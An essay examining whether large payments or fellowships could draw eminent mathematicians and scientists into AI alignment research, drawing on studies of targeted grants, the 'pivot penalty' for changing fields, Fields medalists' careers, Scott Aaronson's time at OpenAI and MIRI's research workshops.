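In the abstract of the 2018 working paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, Myers wrote that moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the 2020 article has no figures and says only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The article's online appendix keeps the fourfold increase but not the dollar amount.

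A dollar price is easy to misread because it is "in expectation". Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder could quadruple it by quadrupling the chance of winning, without making any grant larger. Nobody received an offer of $1 million a year to change topic. It is better to rely on the article's version, which is that expected funding must be about four times as high for a small change of topic.

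Quadrupling the expected funding for a project buys only a very small change in topic. In Myers's example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A typical next project would be a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, in the same species. A project one standard deviation closer to the Zika work would be a dengue vaccine, again in rhesus monkeys. The virologist would find the immunodeficiency project as attractive as the dengue project only if it came with four times the expected funding.

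Some of that price may have little to do with distance. NIH staff told Myers that they used RFAs to fund subjects where the agency had no active grants. If scientists had neglected those subjects because they found them dull, part of the money compensated them for doing work they didn't enjoy. Scientists who find alignment interesting might then move into it for less money than the estimates suggest.

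The research the money funded was no worse than other NIH research. To separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the applicant, Myers compared equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners of RFA grants published 16 to 24 percent more than losers, according to a summary of Myers's working paper by ACSH, an American group that promotes science. With his full set of controls, winning a grant of either kind raised the average standing of the journals a scientist published in by about 7 percent.

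The working paper concluded that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits. The article is more favorable, suggesting that the extra cost of targeted research "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue it. Scientists who applied to RFAs had published about as many papers as other applicants before applying, and they published about 14 percent more afterward. These findings don't show what happens when a scientist makes a much larger change than moving from one monkey vaccine to another.

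### Why a laboratory grant is unlike a salary

Grants pay for assistants, animals, overheads and equipment, and single pieces of laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000. Scientists can't spend this money on themselves, so Myers measured how they trade off their choice of topic against research funding. In a 2019 London School of Economics blog post, Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in grant money to change topic by 30 percent. Nobody knows how much scientists value grant money relative to income, but if a grant dollar were worth 20 cents of income to them, $800,000 in personal pay would be just as attractive.

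A mathematician moving into alignment would not need a new laboratory, which should also lower the price. The less tangible obstacles Myers lists would remain, including the limits of specialized knowledge and scientists' preferences about their work. Both are probably greater for a number theorist asked to think about machine learning than for a virologist asked to study a different virus.

In other ways a grant is easier to accept than Colbourn's fellowship. Scientists who win a grant keep their job, students and reputation, and often continue other projects. Colbourn's fellows would work only on alignment for a year or more, and they might fall behind in their own field even with their old jobs kept open.

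Myers also noticed that grants almost always pay for doing science, and he knew of none meant only to let a scientist change direction. If learning a new field is the hardest part of switching, he argued, some researchers may be stuck on topics they would gladly leave. A paid retreat or sabbatical like Colbourn's would address this directly, since its fellows would not have to produce results while they learned.

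A recruiter also doesn't have to pay the average price. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape (2023)*, a study of how high-energy physicists change subjects, points out that some scientists in any area can switch more easily than others, so the cost per person rises as more of them have to move. A government that wants to redirect a whole discipline must pay for reluctant people too, but an alignment funder who wants 20 mathematicians can look for 20 who are already curious about alignment.

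### How much pay scientists give up for freedom

Scott Stern's 2004 paper *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* examined personal pay more directly, testing whether scientists accept lower salaries from companies that let them take part in open science, for instance by publishing their results. Stern compared several job offers made to the same person. Comparing the salaries of different people would give the wrong answer, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. The data covered 121 offers to 52 scientists, according to Azoulay (2024) in *Open Science as an Economic Institution*.

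His model shows why the result could have gone either way. For a scientist of ability g, the wage in a job without open science is g, and the wage in a job with it is

g + g(kβ − α)

Here α is how much the scientist enjoys taking part in science, β is how much the company earns from that participation, and k is the scientist's share of those earnings. A company that profits from its researchers' contacts with other scientists might pay them more. Participation therefore lowers the wage only if α is greater than kβ, meaning that the scientist's enjoyment outweighs their share of the gains. Stern found that job offers with more scientific freedom paid less, so the scientists who accepted them were in effect giving up wages for that freedom.

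Later work qualifies this. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked doctoral candidates in science and engineering how much more a job would have to pay before they would give up publishing. The answers varied widely, and some candidates placed little value on publishing. Stern's scientists were also near the start of their careers, so their choices are weak evidence of what a Fields medalist would want. A scientist who insists on publishing might still accept an employer's choice of topic.

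A funder may have to choose between controlling research and paying less for it. Azoulay describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein in which an employer can choose a project's direction or let the researcher choose and pay a lower wage. Suppose a project needs five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and is worth $10 million once complete. Ignoring wages, ensuring that the researcher takes the right last step is worth $5 million, but ensuring the right first step is worth only about $310,000. If freedom lowers the wage bill by $500,000, the employer should grant it at the beginning and take control at the end.

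Many people consider alignment research to be at an early stage, which supports Colbourn's plan to leave his fellows unsupervised. But an unsupervised mathematician can return to number theory almost immediately. The plan depends on the researcher's preferred direction sometimes being the useful one. A fellowship that buys no control over the topic works only if its fellows become interested in alignment, so the purpose of the money is to get them to look at it properly.

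### Did the money change the topic or only the employer?

Advocates of large offers often point to famous people who have moved for money. Laurent Lafforgue, one of Huawei's four Fields medalists, left the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques near Paris in 2021. He had won his medal for work on the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other branches of mathematics. At Huawei he worked on toposes, abstract structures that he hoped would be useful for AI, but he had become absorbed in them years before the company hired him. Huawei paid him to continue that work, and the other medalists also stayed near their own subjects, as Colbourn conceded.

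China's Young Thousand Talents program, which began in about 2010, offered early-career scientists abroad a personal bonus and a much larger sum for research if they took full-time jobs in China. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang reported in *Science* in 2023 that it attracted very good scientists, though generally not the best. Those who returned published more papers as heads of their own teams than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger groups. The program did not require scientists to change fields, so its success shows that money can get them to move and make them more productive, but not that it can change what they work on.

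In 2011, *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering highly cited researchers about $72,000 a year for part-time posts. They had to spend a few weeks on campus and list the university as a second affiliation, which helped it in international rankings. Dozens accepted. Many eminent scientists will evidently take money for a post that barely affects their work, and a badly designed alignment fellowship could pay much more for the same arrangement.

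Scientists who joined the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies did change what they worked on. Jim Simons, a geometer who had chaired the mathematics department at Stony Brook University, founded the firm and hired other mathematicians to predict prices. In 1993 he recruited Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who had worked on speech recognition at IBM, and they stayed for decades. A commenter in P.'s thread gave the more recent example of Abhinav Kumar, who helped prove which sphere packing is densest in 24 dimensions and left an associate professorship at MIT to join the firm.

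Renaissance offered its researchers more than pay. They worked with colleagues of similar ability on problems that suited their training, since finding faint patterns in prices is much like recognizing words in noisy recordings. They could also see quite soon whether an idea made money. An alignment fellowship could match the salary and perhaps the colleagues, but not the fast feedback. Renaissance's recruits are also only the people who said yes, and without knowing how many mathematicians the firm approached, nobody can work out what share would change topic for a fortune.

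The mathematicians who have joined AI companies fall somewhere in between. In late 2025 Ken Ono, a prominent number theorist, left the University of Virginia for Axiom, a startup that builds AI systems to do mathematics. Its founder, Carina Hong, had been his student. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, two younger mathematicians, were by then at OpenAI, using its models on unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. They had changed their employer and their methods but still worked largely on mathematics. It is not publicly known how much pay influenced any of them.

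These moves show that some mathematicians will leave secure academic jobs for AI when the work is close enough to what they already do. They are less encouraging for alignment than they seem, because making a model better at mathematics is usually capabilities research. Funders who want to recruit number theorists to alignment now have to compete with companies that would let them keep working on number theory.

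### What made the difference, and did it last?

When money did change the topic, the new work was close enough for the recruits to use what they knew. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* found a similar pattern among high-energy physicists, who had no special offer. As their field's priorities changed, they moved between subjects in a way that limited how much they had to learn. A funder would therefore do better to offer a probability theorist a question about how learning algorithms behave than to give a geometer a general reading list on AI risk.

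Colleagues can also keep people out of a subject. In a later study, Azoulay and two coauthors found that when a star died early, researchers who had never worked with the star moved into the area and made up for the papers that collaborators no longer wrote. Fewer newcomers arrived where the remaining researchers were tightly knit. Nobody paid the newcomers to come, so a funder might attract some outsiders just by making alignment easier to enter, for example by including a few respected mathematicians from outside the existing schools on the panel that invites fellows. This is another argument for Wentworth's separate community of physicists.

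In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a national sample of American academics how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on those without tenure. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. The survey did not observe actual behavior, but its results suggest that an eminent professor with a guaranteed job to return to would suit a long, risky project.

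It is less certain whether scientists stay on a topic after the money stops. Myers wrote in his 2019 article that RFA winners' extra output and their shift toward the RFA's topic both faded after four to five years, and that a lasting change might take much larger sums. In his 2024 slides, he answers "yes" to whether redirections persist. The data in the appendix to his 2020 article cover only five years after a grant, which is too short to settle the question.

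Evidence from Europe mostly supports his earlier view. The Research on Research Institute's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* compared what Norwegian and Swiss scientists published before, during and after targeted grants with the publications of scientists who had won ordinary grants. The comparison matters because scientists' topics also drift without targeted grants. According to *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched*, from the news service Science|Business, the study concluded that targeted calls do not change what scientists study in the longer term.

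In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) compared the winners of a set of Swedish grant calls with rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. They warn that they could not fully separate the effect of the money from differences in who sought it. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites their study, along with Myers's, as evidence that targeted funding can cause temporary shifts in what scientists work on.

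Scientists may also change their proposals more than their research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research (2023)* compared European Union and NIH programs and found that strategic funding clearly changed which projects funders chose but had a more moderate effect on the publications that followed. An alignment funder should expect some of the same, because a mathematician who wants to continue an old line of work can usually write a paragraph about its relevance to AI, and a funder without expertise may not be able to tell whether the work is relevant.

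The people at Renaissance who stayed in their new field were still being paid to work in it. Simons had enough money to do as he pleased, and late in life he returned to publishing geometry. This is a reason to spread payments to alignment researchers over time. The $5 million that Colbourn would pay one person for a year could instead pay $500,000 a year for ten years, still several times a professor's salary.

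## How well do established scientists do after changing fields?

A ten-year salary is worth paying only if the recruit becomes good at alignment. Hill, Yin and colleagues examined 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents for *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), the largest study of how scientists' work fares when they change fields. They found a "pivot penalty": the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had.

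### How large is the penalty?

Hill and colleagues judged distance by the journals a paper cites. For each author, they counted how often every journal appeared in the reference lists of the previous three years' papers, then compared those counts with the references in the new paper:

pivot size = 1 − (R_new · R_old) / (|R_new| × |R_old|)

R_new and R_old are the two sets of counts, treated as vectors. The dot means multiplying the counts journal by journal and adding the products, and |R| is a vector's length. A paper scores 0 if it cites the author's usual journals in the usual proportions, and 1 if it cites only journals that the earlier papers didn't. If the earlier papers cited journals A and B equally and the new one cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5.

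Three scientists who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the pivot scores. One had been studying viruses in camels and bats and scored 0.18. Another had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines and scored 0.51. The third had modeled urban crime before forecasting the pandemic and scored 0.95.

A paper counted as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5 percent for its field and year. The smallest pivots produced hits 7.4 percent of the time and the largest only 2.2 percent. Weaker scientists might move more often, so the researchers also compared each person's papers with one another. An earlier version of the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024), found that people's smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than their other papers, and their largest pivots 1.8 points less likely. The gap is therefore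 3.9 points within each person's work, compared with 5.2 points overall, so differences between people explain only a minority of the overall gap.

The penalty appeared in 93.5 percent of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in most of them it grew over the five decades. When scientists entered one of 22 broad fields for the first time, their chance of a hit fell by about 40 percent. A number theorist who took up machine learning would be making roughly this kind of change.

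Early-career scientists also showed the penalty. In one comparison, it grew by 1.6 percent for each year since a scientist's first paper. Hill and colleagues call this small, but over 30 years it would make the penalty about 50 percent larger. In another comparison, limited to people who had published exactly five papers in three years, the newest researchers had the largest penalty, though that difference could easily be chance. The penalty appeared in large and small teams, and in papers with and without grants. It also remained when Hill and colleagues controlled for several of these factors at once, along with the impact of each author's earlier work. That adjustment accounts for ordinary differences in past success, but it provides little evidence about people as eminent as Fields medalists.

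### Is the new work worse, or only less cited?

How much the penalty should concern a funder depends on its cause. If established researchers ignore good work by newcomers, the penalty hardly matters for alignment, because a sound solution would be valuable whoever found it. If newcomers do worse work, recruiting them is somewhat less appealing.

Several commentators suspected unfairness in the pivot penalty. *Nature*'s editorial *Researchers who 'pivot' into new fields* (2025) argued that such researchers should not receive a citation penalty. In Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’*, the Yale biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu wrote that the finding supports a cynical view of science, in which recognition depends on networks and pedigree. He also accepted that part of the penalty reflects the difficulty of learning a new field, and thought that learning one should be difficult.

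Reputation seems to explain some of the penalty, but not most of it. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person in the same journal, which would have reached much the same readers, the penalty was only 26 percent smaller. Preprints, which authors release before a journal has accepted them, showed a similar pattern. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were eventually published, but only two-thirds of those with the largest were published within five years. In the 2024 version, the stock market also valued companies' highest-pivot patents 29 percent below their lowest-pivot ones, and investors have little reason to care whether an inventor belongs to the right academic circle.

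The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained one evaluation of the 2024 version. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) lists the evaluator's concerns that the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, that rewards might arrive late, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that fields might be a better measure than journals. The published study addresses some of these concerns. Counting citations over two, five or ten years made little difference, so late recognition could offset the penalty only if it took more than a decade. Pivots also carried a penalty when the study used 154 fields instead of journals to measure them.

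Journals remain a poor guide in computing, however, because much of its research appears at conferences, and databases often treat each year's conference as a new journal. A researcher who never changes topic can therefore appear to pivot every year. The three largest fields that showed no penalty were all small branches of computing, although its larger branches showed the usual pattern. The measure would have the same problem in alignment, since machine learning relies heavily on conferences.

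Large pivots are especially rare among the most cited papers, which counts against critics' suspicion that the average hides a few enormous successes. At thresholds from the top 10 percent to the top 0.1 percent, papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely to qualify as papers with large ones. This weakens the case for a recruiter to accept many failures in the hope of a breakthrough. However, the finding depends on citations, which may not reflect the importance of an idea that starts a field.

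The three-year window is a more important limitation for recruitment. Once a scientist has published in a new field for three years, further work there counts as a small pivot, so the study mostly measures the initial disadvantage of changing fields. Dashun Wang, who led the research with Benjamin Jones, told Physics World in *Thinking of switching research fields?* that changing direction is a disadvantage "at least initially". Measuring distance from a scientist's entire earlier output gave similar results, but the study did not follow people who moved once and stayed.

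### COVID-19 and retracted papers

Alignment's advocates might hope that newcomers do better when a problem is new and urgent. The pandemic provided a test, because COVID-19 was new to everyone. Hill and colleagues compared about 83,000 papers on the disease with 2.63 million others from 2020. The papers were too recent to have many citations, so the researchers estimated their impact from the share of earlier papers in the same journal that had become highly cited.

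Papers about COVID-19 appeared in much better journals than papers on other subjects with similar pivots. But COVID-19 papers with larger pivots still did worse than those with smaller ones, and because pandemic research involved unusually large pivots, this penalty canceled most of the benefit. In the 2024 version, the 45 percent of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared in weaker journals, on average, than papers on other subjects with median or smaller pivots.

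The field-by-field results were less discouraging. The penalty appeared in 89.5 percent of fields for ordinary papers from 2020 but in only 59.5 percent for COVID-19 papers. Some fields had few COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference may be noise. The difference could also mean that in many fields nobody had much of a head start on COVID-19.

Scientists usually choose when to move, and those who are doing badly may move more. To get around this, Hill and colleagues studied people who had repeatedly cited a paper that was later retracted, which gave them an outside reason to change direction. Compared with similar researchers, their average pivot size rose by 0.037 and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. Based on the usual penalty within a person's own work, a move that small would lower the hit rate by only about 0.2 points. Either reluctant moves do much more harm than voluntary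 ones, or losing part of the basis for their research hurt these scientists in other ways. The result is evidence that moving itself lowers the hit rate, but it probably exaggerates the effect. Alignment recruits would move voluntarily, which should count in their favor.

### Do people who change topics have newer ideas?

Research on topic switching over longer periods gives mixed results. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that physicists and computer scientists who switched topics more often in their first 12 years published less and received fewer citations per paper. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* described a later study by Tao Jia and colleagues as reassuring for young researchers considering a new direction.

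The careers feature *What's the best way to change research fields?* mentions a 2025 study of 1.4 million scientists that found a correlation between switching topics and more innovative work. People who moved introduced new ideas and combined different perspectives. This need not contradict Hill and colleagues, who also found that large pivots bring together journals that other papers rarely cite together. New combinations don't necessarily lead to later impact, and large pivots tended to lack a grounding in established knowledge. The correlation in the 2025 study also doesn't show that switching makes scientists more innovative, since inventive people may switch more often because they get bored sooner.

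*Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) attributes the disagreement between studies partly to such confounding. Strong young scientists are more likely to explore emerging and interdisciplinary topics, so switching can look beneficial even if it doesn't help them. The studies also measure switching in different ways.

Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, surveyed 270 life scientists and traced their publications for 15 years after their doctorates. Those who spent longer on their first topic tended to produce more novel work up to a point, and less novel work beyond it. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that recruits need enough time in one subject to develop expertise they can bring to a new one.

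The main disadvantage of changing fields before a career begins seems to be lost time. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large American research university. About 38 percent of applicants wanted to enter a field other than that of their last degree. After controlling for grades and other characteristics, the average change of field was associated with a 5.3 percent lower chance of admission. Among those who enrolled, it was associated with a 10.7 percent lower rate of graduating at any given time. Students who changed fields had about as many publications and citations as other students, and were no more likely to reach the top 20 percent. Universities had already rejected the applicants they had the least confidence in, so a program that admitted everyone might see a larger gap.

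### What did Fields medalists do with their freedom?

In 2015 the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran published a study of people much closer to Colbourn's candidates. They compared Fields Medal winners with contenders, mathematicians of similar distinction who had won other major prizes but not the medal. Both groups had published at similar rates until the year of the award, but afterward the medalists published less.

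Borjas and Doran used the subject codes on mathematicians' papers to measure how far they had moved from their earlier topics. After winning the Fields Medal, mathematicians became much more likely to try unfamiliar topics, some outside pure mathematics, such as economics and biology. This accounted for about half of the fall in their output, because papers take longer to write in a field one is still learning.

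These results qualify what Yudkowsky's advisers told him about people at this level. Some medalists change topics, and the medal's prize money, about $15,000 Canadian, is too small to explain why. Secure reputations apparently let them follow their curiosity, so a funder might find more mathematicians willing to switch soon after a major award than before one.

The same freedom makes their output harder to predict. Committees award the medal for past work, often to people at or just past their best, so their output might have fallen anyway, although comparing them with other prizewinners should remove much of this effect. Paper counts also don't measure whether one strange paper in biology was worth three competent ones in geometry. Given the study, a funder has good reason to expect a slow start, even from eminent scientists.

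### When do outsiders do well?

Outsiders appeared to do much better in the later study by Azoulay and two coauthors, which examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After a death, the number of papers in the field by researchers who had never worked with the deceased scientist rose by about 8 percent. Newcomers who entered after the deaths wrote papers that were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and they drew on different earlier research than the people already in the field.

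Part of the contrast with the pivot penalty comes from how far the scientists moved. The study defined each star's field narrowly, using the same kind of text comparison that Myers used to measure scientists' distance from a grant topic. Many of the outsiders were life scientists from neighboring subjects, so they brought something new without having to learn biology from scratch. They also chose when to enter, doing so when a dominant figure was gone and they had something to contribute. Mathematicians recruited for their fame would not necessarily have either advantage.

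Advocates of recruiting outsiders often think of a more dramatic precedent, the physicists who helped found molecular biology. Max Delbrück trained as a theoretical physicist and went to the California Institute of Technology in 1937 to work on heredity. He joined Emory Ellis, who was already studying phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and in 1939 they published a quantitative account of how phages multiply. In 1943 Delbrück and Salvador Luria, who had trained in medicine, used the statistics of bacterial colonies to show that bacteria become resistant to phages through random mutations. The two later shared a Nobel Prize with Alfred Hershey.

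Francis Crick also had a physics degree. He began working in biology in 1947 and found the structure of DNA in 1953 with James Watson, who had trained as a biologist. They relied on X-ray evidence from the laboratory that employed Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist, and Maurice Wilkins, another former physicist. Physics gave these newcomers useful habits and methods, such as preferring to study very simple organisms and inferring a molecule's shape from scattered X-rays.

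Erwin Schrödinger is a less convincing example, though Ogbunu counts him among the successes. He did no experiments in biology, and the molecular biologist Max Perutz later judged that the correct parts of his 1944 book *What Is Life?* were not original and that most of the original parts were already known to be wrong. The book did draw several physicists into the field, which may have been Schrödinger's greatest contribution to biology.

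Other hopes were mostly disappointed. Delbrück had expected biology to reveal a paradox that would require new physical principles, as the study of atoms had, but chemistry turned out to explain how heredity works. He spent much of his later career studying how a fungus responds to light, without matching his earlier success. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed a scheme by which DNA might specify proteins, which was wrong but led others to think about the genetic code.

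Even this list leaves out most of the people needed to judge the odds. Historians write about Crick and Delbrück because they succeeded, while a physicist who spent three years on bacteria and went back to optics left little trace. Twenty major contributors would make recruiting physicists a very good investment if 100 had tried, and a much poorer one if 5,000 had, but no one has counted how many tried. The history shows that outsiders can transform a field, which a penalty measured over millions of papers could never rule out, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

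### Would alignment be easier or harder to enter?

Colbourn hopes that a week of reading might be enough because alignment has no settled paradigm. The growth of the pivot penalty gives him some support. Hill and colleagues connect this growth to increasing specialization, because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. A young field has accumulated less knowledge, so newcomers should have less to catch up on.

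This is most plausible for theoretical work. Much of alignment research now consists of experiments on large models, and the people who do them well have years of practice in machine learning. COVID-19 research was similar, in that the disease was new but scientists studied it with old methods that virologists knew and crime modelers did not.

Poor feedback in alignment research could make newcomers' disadvantage larger or smaller. As a beginner in phage research, Delbrück could discover his mistakes quickly, because an experiment set up in the afternoon often gave a clear result the next morning. Someone with a mistaken theory about superhuman AI might work on it for years. But experience is valuable mainly where people find out that they were wrong. If established alignment researchers never have, ten years in the field may have taught them less than ten years in virology would. Newcomers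 would then be at less of a disadvantage, because the established researchers would be doing badly too. Those researchers would still know which ideas had already failed, which is why Soares thinks it may matter to have grown up with earlier attempts.

On balance, the penalty is probably smaller for theorists than in most sciences and about normal for experimenters, though nobody has measured it.

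A star could take a large penalty and still do better than the people already available, which is the comparison that matters to a recruiter. The next table compares a star's chance of reaching 200 citations, after each of the penalties above, with that of a median researcher who stays in the field. It starts from the Q-factor model's estimates for the best physicist in 100 and the median physicist.

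| Assumed fall in the star's chance | Star's chance per paper | Compared with median insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68% | 40 times |
| 40%, as on entering a new broad field | 0.41% | 24 times |
| 70%, the gap between smallest and largest pivots | 0.20% | 12 times |
| 86%, a sevenfold fall | 0.10% | 6 times |

At $500,000 a year, five times a physicist's pay of $100,000, the star would be worth the money in every row. At Colbourn's $5 million, 50 times the physicist's pay, the star would not be worth it in any row unless the goal was a breakthrough much rarer than 200 citations. This assumes that a star's advantage carries over to the new field, but any part that comes from education and knowledge would help less after a move.

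Wang recommends pairing newcomers to a field with scholars established in it, and Delbrück and Crick both had such partners, but the statistical evidence is less clear. COVID-19 papers had about 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, and papers whose authors had not worked together before tended to do better. Among those papers, though, larger pivots still did worse, so new coauthors did not remove the penalty. The comparison counted anyone the author had not worked with before as a new coauthor, including people who knew no more about the subject, so it may understate how much an expert partner would help.

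Xiang and colleagues came closer to testing this. The admissions penalty was about 74 percent smaller for applicants with a recommender who published in the field they wanted to enter. The difference was not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, though it was on two others. Such a recommender may also do more to reassure a committee than to improve the applicant's later research.

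In alignment, an experienced partner's most useful knowledge would be of failed attempts that were never published. Wentworth's separate community of physicists would miss much of this knowledge and have to repeat some of the failures. Colbourn's dinners with alignment researchers would pass some of it on, but two weeks is short compared with the two years Delbrück had with Ellis before their first major paper, or the six years between Crick's move into biology and the double helix. A one-year fellowship would fund the hardest part of the move but end before most of the benefit could appear.

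## What happened when eminent researchers came to AI safety?

The closest thing to a trial of Colbourn's fellowship began in June 2022, when Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work for OpenAI. He was 41 and best known for his research on what quantum computers can and cannot do.

### Aaronson at OpenAI

Earlier that year, readers of Aaronson's blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. In *OpenAI!*, his announcement of the move, Aaronson recalled telling them that he cared less about money than about having an absorbing technical problem. It could be a small problem, as long as he had an unusual angle on it and might be able to solve it. He said he had a terrible record of working on subjects just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. After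 long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson decided he was serious.

He could easily combine the job with his old one, working mostly from home in Texas and keeping 30 percent of his time for his quantum computing center and students. The leave was planned for one year but lasted two. His pay is not public. A commenter in P.'s thread recalled that Aaronson had named $500,000 as his price for a year's leave, a tenth of Colbourn's figure. Aaronson later mentioned in *Openness on OpenAI* that as a temporary contractor he had no shares in the company.

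The same offer would probably have failed ten years earlier. Aaronson had known of Yudkowsky's warnings since about 2005, but stayed away because he thought any work done that early would be useless or harmful. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. GPT-3 and similar systems had made the danger easier to believe in and allowed researchers to test their ideas, and Paul Christiano, his former undergraduate student at MIT, had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory of alignment. Christiano's work thus helped draw an older researcher into the field, whereas recruiters hope that a star will attract younger ones. Aaronson also admitted that he had waited until the subject was respectable.

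OpenAI hoped Aaronson could apply famous theorems about interactive proofs. These show that a weak but honest verifier can check the claims of an immensely powerful and untrustworthy prover by asking it the right questions. People who must supervise an AI more capable than themselves are in a similar position to the verifier. But Aaronson explained in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025) that the theorems apply only to claims someone has already stated mathematically. Nobody knows how to state "this AI will be nice" that way, and he suspects that doing so is most of the problem.

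His best-known result concerned something else, a way to watermark text so that a program can later recognize it as the work of a particular AI. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability p and then picking one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the program picks the word with the largest value of

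r^(1/p)

Suppose one word has a probability of 0.8 and an r of 0.5, while another has a probability of 0.2 and an r of 0.9. Their scores are 0.42 and 0.59, so the program picks the less likely word. The values of r look random to anyone without the key, and a word with a probability of 0.2 is still picked a fifth of the time, so the text is as good as before. Someone with the key can recalculate r for every word in a document. The values average one half in ordinary text and are higher in watermarked text, and in a long enough document the difference is unmistakable.

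Aaronson proposed this soon after he arrived, before the release of ChatGPT, and spent part of his last months at OpenAI trying to get the company to use it. OpenAI never did. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he says one reason was fear of losing customers. Google DeepMind has put a very similar scheme into its Gemini models, but when he gave his 2025 talk, people still had to apply for access to the detector. Translating a text into French and back removes the watermark.

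Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment have told him they care about superintelligence, not students who cheat on essays. He replies that watermarking raises the general question of whether anyone can mark an AI so that its output always remains recognizable. The reply is reasonable, but a scheme that fails when someone uses a translation program would not restrain a superintelligence, and Aaronson doesn't claim that it would.

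By his own account, after more than three years he still had no "systematic answer" to what a theorist can do for alignment, and he described the field's progress as almost entirely experimental. He did have a collection of separate problems on which theory had helped or might help.

One of them came from Christiano, who conjectures that if a neural network has some striking property that a random network would almost never have, there must be a short explanation that someone could check. Aaronson doubts it. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, worked out which kinds of network the question makes sense for. In many random networks the output is nearly the same whatever the input, which makes the question impossible or trivial to answer. They showed that very wide networks avoid this only if the function that each neuron computes averages zero over a bell curve. This careful preliminary result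 leaves the conjecture open.

Aaronson has stayed in the field, which the research on targeted grants gave little reason to expect. In May 2024 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited him, resigned from OpenAI, and the company broke up the team they had led. Aaronson wrote at the time that avoiding the subject for 15 years seemed "a huge mistake". In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave him a three-year grant to build a research group in Austin. The group already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates. He still works on quantum computing, and in 2024 he expected to always be an academic first.

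Aaronson now has money, students and the respect of his colleagues, and he is publicly asking for problems. He wants his group to be a "theory consulting shop" to which anyone in alignment can bring a mathematical question. If he lacks good questions, ten more theorists of his ability hired by a funder might spend their first year looking for problems to work on.

### MIRI's professors and its workshops

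Yudkowsky's evidence that pay does not work on professors is harder to examine. He wrote that "we have already extensively verified" it, but MIRI appears never to have published whom it approached, how much it offered, or what the professors said. The records it has published are about workshops.

MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 workshops held between November 2012 and July 2018. The early ones were mostly about logic. One recurring topic was a program that can rewrite itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The logician Martin Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of mathematics cannot prove that its own proofs are always trustworthy. Such a program could therefore approve only successors that relied on weaker mathematics than its own.

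The workshops did produce mathematical results. At the first, four participants used probabilities in place of true and false to get around a classic theorem that no sufficiently rich language can define which of its own sentences are true. Participants in the July 2013 workshop found a flaw in one approach to learning mathematical truths. A system that becomes certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property" can give zero probability to true statements of a slightly more complicated form. MIRI released seven short technical reports after the December workshop, which had 13 participants.

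But the workshops attracted few senior people. MIRI's *2013 in Review* counted 35 researchers at that year's five workshops, of whom 15 had doctorates and three held faculty positions. Almost all were under 30. In the seven months after MIRI began taking applications, 227 plausible candidates applied to attend, and MIRI considered 60 promising. Yudkowsky was then its only full-time researcher, and it expected to hire two of the year's participants.

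The two hires were Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Soares, whom an employer looking for medalists would have missed, was working at Google when he taught himself much of the mathematics on MIRI's recommended reading list in time for the December workshop. He later became head of MIRI.

MIRI's review suggests another reason professors might have declined. The top researchers MIRI wanted to work with most often complained that its problems were not formal enough, or took too much effort to understand. If that is why they declined, they were turning down badly explained problems, and their refusals show little about what they would have done for money. But the review also supports Yudkowsky to some extent. People who treated the problems as ordinary mathematics could work all day on something close to what MIRI wanted and produce nothing it could use. By far the most progress came from people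 who were thinking about AI.

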